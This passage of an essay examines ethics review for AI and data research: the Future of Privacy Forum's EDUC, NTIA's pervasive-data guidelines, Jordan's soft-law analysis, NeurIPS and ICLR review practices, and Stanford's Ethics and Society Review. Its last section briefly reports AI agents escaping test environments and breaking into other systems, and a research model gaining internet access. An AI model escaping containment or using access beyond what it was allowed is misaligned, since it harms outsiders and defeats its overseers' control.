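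The committee that emerged, the EDUC, had a narrower job than an AIRC. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Supporting Responsible Research and Data Protection*, it would review projects in advance if they used data not collected for research and no other board was reviewing them. For instance, a company might want to share its customers' records with a university. The EDUC would recommend ways to improve the project's privacy, security and ethics. Neither that overview nor the launch notice gives it any power to stop a project.

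The EDUC's remit was broad in other ways. In its launch notice, *FPF Ethical Data Use Committee will Support Research*, the Future of Privacy Forum promised advice on harm to groups and society as well as to individuals. An IRB could not weigh much of that harm. The EDUC was also designed around data reuse, which Jordan's AIRC form does not address.

The committee's members were to include academics, ethicists, technologists, privacy professionals and lawyers, who would serve fixed terms after training in subjects such as data protection, AI and applied ethics. Outside specialists would help with technical questions. In the notice, the Forum said it "has launched" the committee, but it also invited companies and researchers to join a final round of pilot testing and asked people to nominate themselves as the first members. Pilot reviews were free in return for feedback, and participants could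 keep their involvement confidential. The committee would presumably have charged for reviews once it was fully running.

No public record shows that the EDUC ever completed a review or who its members were. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) describes an award for responsible data sharing and a series of virtual dinners on the subject, but does not mention the committee. Jordan, the contact for both pilot partners and would-be members, had left by December 2022. The pilot was confidential, so some reviews may have taken place unannounced. But the public cannot judge the advice of a committee that works in secret, a problem that Jordan's 2019 plan for a public registry would have avoided.

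Such a body was still needed in December 2022, when Jordan and colleagues wrote in their guide to data sharing that IRBs had no clear remit to review most secondary uses of data. They added that requiring the boards to review shared corporate data would give them an extra duty without funding. They advised universities to develop a specific process for proposals to use such data and decide what part, if any, an IRB should play in it.

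The Forum called the EDUC independent, and argued that companies reviewing their own projects might be accused of favouritism or "ethics-washing". But the Forum depends on companies. Its corporate supporters in 2022 included Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Acxiom, which trades in consumer data. Draft accounts in its report for 2021 list $7.25 million from membership fees and contributions, or 73% of its revenue, and $2.5 million from grants and special projects. The accounts do not show how much of the $7.25 million came from companies.

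The Future of Privacy Forum's *2020 Annual Report* (2021) credits the organisation's boards, drawn from industry, academia and civil society, with keeping its work "independent of any single stakeholder or stakeholder group". The Forum has so many supporters that no one company is likely to control it, but companies have a common interest in sharing data without much trouble, and the advisory board in 2022 included privacy executives from Google, Meta and IBM. The Forum had also already judged one supporter's work when it gave Google a 2021 award for sharing data on people's movements during the pandemic. The EDUC would often have been reviewing companies that helped pay for its parent organisation, though this doesn't prove that it would have been lenient.

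Universities have a similar conflict when their own IRBs review research that brings in grants. But an IRB's refusal is binding, while a company that disliked the EDUC's advice could ignore it.

### Proposals for research on pervasive data

The federal government took up part of the same problem in December 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on possible guidelines for research with "pervasive data". These are data about people gathered through online services, such as social media posts or readings from a connected car. NTIA's *Ethical Guidelines for Research Using Pervasive Data* (2024) applies the term whether or not the data are public or could identify anyone. Much data reuse falls outside the Common Rule or is exempt from review because the data are public or can't identify anyone.

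The guidelines would have been voluntary and would not have changed existing law. They were also meant for independent researchers who get data from online services, so they would not have covered a company like Ever that used its own customers' photographs. NTIA acknowledged that the Common Rule was not designed to address all the risks this research poses to society. It cited the 2012 Menlo Report as one precedent. That report adapted the Belmont principles to computer security research and added a fourth, respect for law and the public interest.

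In January 2025, a group of civil society organisations urged the NTIA to caution academics against relying on companies that trade in personal data (EPIC, *Joint Civil Society Comments to NTIA re Commercial Data Brokers*, 2025). They reasoned that the United States has no comprehensive privacy law, only federal and state rules for particular industries and kinds of data. A researcher who buys records from a broker may therefore be using information that was collected and sold under few legal limits.

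The consultation closed on 15 January, the latest event listed in Digital Policy Alert's *NTIA ethical guidelines for research with pervasive data*. During the winter and spring, a council at George Washington University worked through the disagreements in the comments. The resulting report, Lenhart's *Next Steps* (2025), appeared in July and was addressed to academia and civil society. According to the Institute for Data Democracy and Politics' announcement, *Ethical Use of Pervasive Data for Research* (2025), the report proposes actions that researchers, funders and civil society groups can take through collaboration, pilots, assessments and further research. These groups can start without waiting for Congress or NTIA, but they cannot make a reluctant company or university take part.

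## Who would enforce AI review: governments, professional bodies, conferences and funders

An IRB can stop a study because federal law gives it that power. In *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Review in a Soft Law Environment* (2021), Jordan argued that AI review boards copy the form of IRBs but lack their legal authority. She noticed that few of the institutions that publish AI principles also propose review boards and explain how they would work. People who call for such boards hope the law will eventually back the boards, but Jordan thought AI lacked the conditions that had produced the older committees. Nothing comparable to the Nuremberg trials had made the public worry about unethical AI research.

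Jordan therefore looked at soft law, meaning codes, standards and commitments that are not legally binding but that people follow partly to protect their reputations. Research ethics relied on soft law from early on. In its Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association told doctors to have their research reviewed by peers and let each country decide whether to make that a legal duty.

Jordan distinguishes controls that act before research, such as ethics boards and trial registries, from those that act afterwards, such as peer review. The two support each other when a journal asks authors for proof that a board approved their study. She calls this combination robust but fallible. One of her examples of its fallibility is Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who broke his profession's norms and was hugely successful for a time.

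### Authority, scope and risk assessment

Jordan groups the obstacles to AI review into authority, scope and risk assessment. She considers authority the most important, because somebody has to "hold the sword". She expects that in a purely voluntary system, the prospect of profit from AI would overwhelm goodwill, much as competition for tenure leads academics into questionable practices.

A body with no legal basis has other weaknesses. It may keep reinventing itself in response to each new controversy. Rival organisations can all publish principles with an equal claim to be followed, so a company can choose the set it likes best. If nobody defines its job, a board may drift from its purpose or fall under the control of local interests.

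To review research alone, Jordan would include computer scientists, experts in the field of application, cybersecurity staff, managers of computing clusters and specialists in export rules. Reviewing commercial products too would add marketers, designers and data engineers, and she concludes that the full group would be unmanageably large. Its members may also follow conflicting codes of ethics, and she asks which code should prevail when the one for computer science professionals is incompatible with the one for advertisers. No recognised body licenses AI professionals as a whole, so none can settle such conflicts by disciplining its members.

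Governments did not agree on what AI was, either. Jordan wrote that a review board in July 2021 would have had to sit uncomfortably "between Silicon Valley, Brussels, and Singapore". She expected a state to eventually settle the definition and which kinds of AI need review.

In discussing risk assessment, Jordan asks when review should begin and which harms it should count. These questions underlie her account of what IRBs miss. Her preferred model is still the biosafety committee, whose rules changed as people learned more about the risks.

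Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael, who edited the special issue containing Jordan's article, asked how much more review a technology needs when companies release it on the open market, given that academics must go through an IRB. To answer, Jordan would have to account for her own observation that the stakes in commercial AI are high enough to tempt firms to cheat.

### The Forest Stewardship Council as a model

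Jordan's example of soft law that works is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies that wood comes from responsibly managed forests. She attributes its credibility to its relationship with the World Wildlife Fund and its reputation for independence. It also certified companies against environmental principles that many other organisations had accepted and helped to write.

Jordan names four bodies that might play this role for AI. The ACM and the IEEE are professional associations for computing and engineering. The other two are non-profits: the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Each would need powerful governments to raise its standing above that of its competitors. She adds that the Future of Privacy Forum, which works in a related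 area, could also emerge in this role, or that a consulting firm such as PwC could set up similar structures with several organisations.

Jordan's byline shows that she worked for the Forum at the time, and by the end of 2022 she was working for PwC. Those jobs don't make either suggestion wrong. She also wrote that AI boards would need commercial neutrality to win legal backing, but she did not apply that test to the Forum, which depends on corporate supporters, or to a firm that sells advice to companies.

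A bigger weakness of the comparison with forestry is that a certifier of AI research would have much less leverage. The Council can withhold a label that timber companies want because their customers look for it, but few people choose AI research by its ethics label. Jordan doubted that the organisations calling for review would risk their money or reputations on it, and thought early adopters would need protection in case the system failed.

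Researchers do need publications and money, however. Conferences control some of the publications and funders control much of the money, and by 2021 one conference and one funder were already using that control.

### NeurIPS: review at publication

NeurIPS is one of the world's largest AI conferences, and a paper there can matter as much in the field as one in a leading journal. In 2020 it began to require a broader impact statement covering the ethical aspects and future consequences of the work, good and bad. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply.

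The broader impact requirement covered much more than IRB review does. As Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, it applied to research without human subjects and required researchers to address later uses, which IRBs should not consider under the Common Rule. But researchers only had to meet the requirement after they had finished the research.

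The conference was unclear about penalties. It told authors in one place that it would not reject a paper solely because of its broader impact statement, and in another that it might reject one on ethical grounds, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021).

A separate ethics review had more force. If technical reviewers flagged a paper that also had strong technical reviews, the organisers passed it to a group of ethics advisers. According to Prunkl and colleagues, they forwarded 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data sets. So a conference can make authors change their data as well as their wording. But NeurIPS received over 11,000 submissions that year, so the advisers saw only about one in a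 thousand.

Most of the statements were short. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 from the accepted papers and found a mean length of 169 words. About 10% of authors in effect opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Words related to "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and words related to "negative" 3.6 times.

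Statements in computer vision, the field that includes face recognition, averaged 166 words. Those in language processing averaged 223, excluding the 4,337-word statement in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Length is a crude measure of how much thought went into a statement, and a long one can still leave out the hardest question.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Some authors worked through a specific case, such as using their method in parole decisions. Others named a field their work might affect without explaining how, or wrote that the consequences would depend on the application. The same paper cites a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on their statement. They tended to see it as a burden.

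Better statements would not have changed the fact that conferences review research after it is done. For a paper at an earlier conference, SIGCOMM 2015, researchers had studied internet censorship by using the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites they could reach. Prunkl and colleagues report that the programme committee, after a long debate, published the paper with a note about the ethical controversy. Rejecting it might have discouraged others from running similar studies, but these tests had already been run without consent.

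### The NeurIPS checklist and the rules in 2026

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. Its 2021 chairs said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. NeurIPS (2021) replaced the statement with a checklist developed with dozens of researchers and outside ethics experts. It included a question about whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The conference encouraged authors to discuss harm and made clear that it could reject papers on ethical grounds, as Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) describe in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*.

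The checklist is still compulsory in 2026, and under its guidelines NeurIPS rejects papers without one before review. The NeurIPS main track handbook (2026) tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm. However, discussing harm in the main text now uses some of the nine pages authors are allowed, whereas the 2020 statement did not count towards the limit.

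Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS can only advise, but in extreme cases the programme chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. The conference's call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) describes such rejections as rare and reserved for gross violations, and adds that in past cases the authors received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. The conference can also investigate a paper after publication, withdraw its published status and inform the authors' institutions.

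These rules apply to companies as well as universities. Ashurst and colleagues found that 39% of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2020 had at least one author from industry. Under the current code of ethics, researchers who create a data set from real people's data should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not, and they should keep identifying information to a minimum even if the data are public.

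If IBM had submitted its collection of Flickr faces under these rules, it would have had to explain the lack of consent, even though the Common Rule probably did not require consent. But IBM would already have made the collection, and it could have published elsewhere if it was rejected.

Authors often take rejected work elsewhere without changing it much. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues studied another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), because it makes all submissions and reviews public. They found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and they traced 446 of those to later public versions.

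In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153 they had mainly changed how they wrote about it. They had changed the methods or procedures in question in only 76 cases (17%), for example by adding consent, removing identifying details or restricting access to data. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions once the paper had been rejected.

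The 17% figure may understate the influence of ethics review, since the sample leaves out accepted papers, as well as projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Some flags may also have been mistaken, in which case leaving the research unchanged was reasonable. But the pattern fits Jordan's worry about voluntary systems, because many authors stopped cooperating when the reviewers lost leverage.

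Nishi and colleagues want authors to confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. They also suggest an ethics review before authors may submit a full paper. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI had similarly urged research leaders to consider downstream consequences earlier and conferences to review risky papers separately.

In 2022, Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership and ten co-authors, including Jordan, published *Advancing Ethics Review Practices in AI Research*. They called for the field to try different kinds of ethics review and study their effects. This approach was more experimental than Jordan's 2019 plan, which would have set up a complete national system at once.

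### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review: review before funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) takes place before the research begins, as Jordan thought review should. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR* how they designed the process and ran it in its first year. A large AI institute at the university agreed not to release grant money until applicants had completed the process.

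Applicants attach a statement to their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Then they set out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their design applies them. The designers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely.

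The institute first selects, on merit, the proposals it would like to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one, including one from outside the proposal's broad field. The panel has included anthropologists, computer scientists, doctors and philosophers, but no members of the affected communities, which the designers acknowledge as a limitation. Panellists rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. If panellists are worried, the researchers must respond, sometimes more than once. The panel can recommend against funding as a last resort, but the institute makes the final decision.

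The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a further response on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 smaller ones, and in the end it supported every project. This could mean that the panel improved the weaker proposals, or that it was reluctant to refuse its colleagues.

One of the large projects was to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would concentrate on those least likely to drop out. While the plan was still easy to change, the researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups and consult experts in educational equity.

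The panel had less success with a project to build technology that detects stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The researchers' reply covered data protection but not what might happen once somebody sold the technology. The panel eventually accepted their promise to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. That promise would not bind an employer who bought a version without those features.

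Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% said the ESR had influenced their design, as did 67% of those who had been asked for a further response. All respondents were willing to go through it again. The results are encouraging, but they come from researchers whose grants had been approved, a few of whom had applied partly because of the ESR. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the survey didn't measure what the researchers would have done without it. The survey also can't show whether the projects did less harm.

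The conversation with the ESR panel probably matters more than the form. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their work in a grant application. Few mentioned environmental risks, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, the researchers said they had lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task. Applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields, and the ESR panel provides roughly the same kind of help.

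The ESR also partly answers Jordan's doubts about authority. She wrote in 2021 that it was difficult to see where an AI review board could come from under soft law alone, but Stanford's had already been running for a year. It needed no legislation because a funder may attach conditions to its own money. But researchers with other funding can avoid it, companies that pay for their own research are not subject to it, and the institute could drop the requirement at any time. Jordan's AIRC would be backed by law, so it would not depend on one funder's willingness to require review.

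### Company reviews and new laws in 2026

Companies now do some reviewing of their own. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and again before release. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause must have cost OpenAI something, so Jordan's view that commercial incentives would overwhelm voluntary systems was too sweeping. But the company stopped only after a problem occurred, and no outsider can hold it to its own rules. A new Illinois law will add some outside scrutiny by requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). This gives reviewers the legal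 backing Jordan wanted, although an annual audit is not the same as approval before each project starts.

AI research itself may still fall outside regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that leaves a laboratory test by accident does not clearly fit either category. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover harm to outsiders from a model still under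 test. An IRB probably would not have reviewed the test either, since it was privately funded and had no human subjects.
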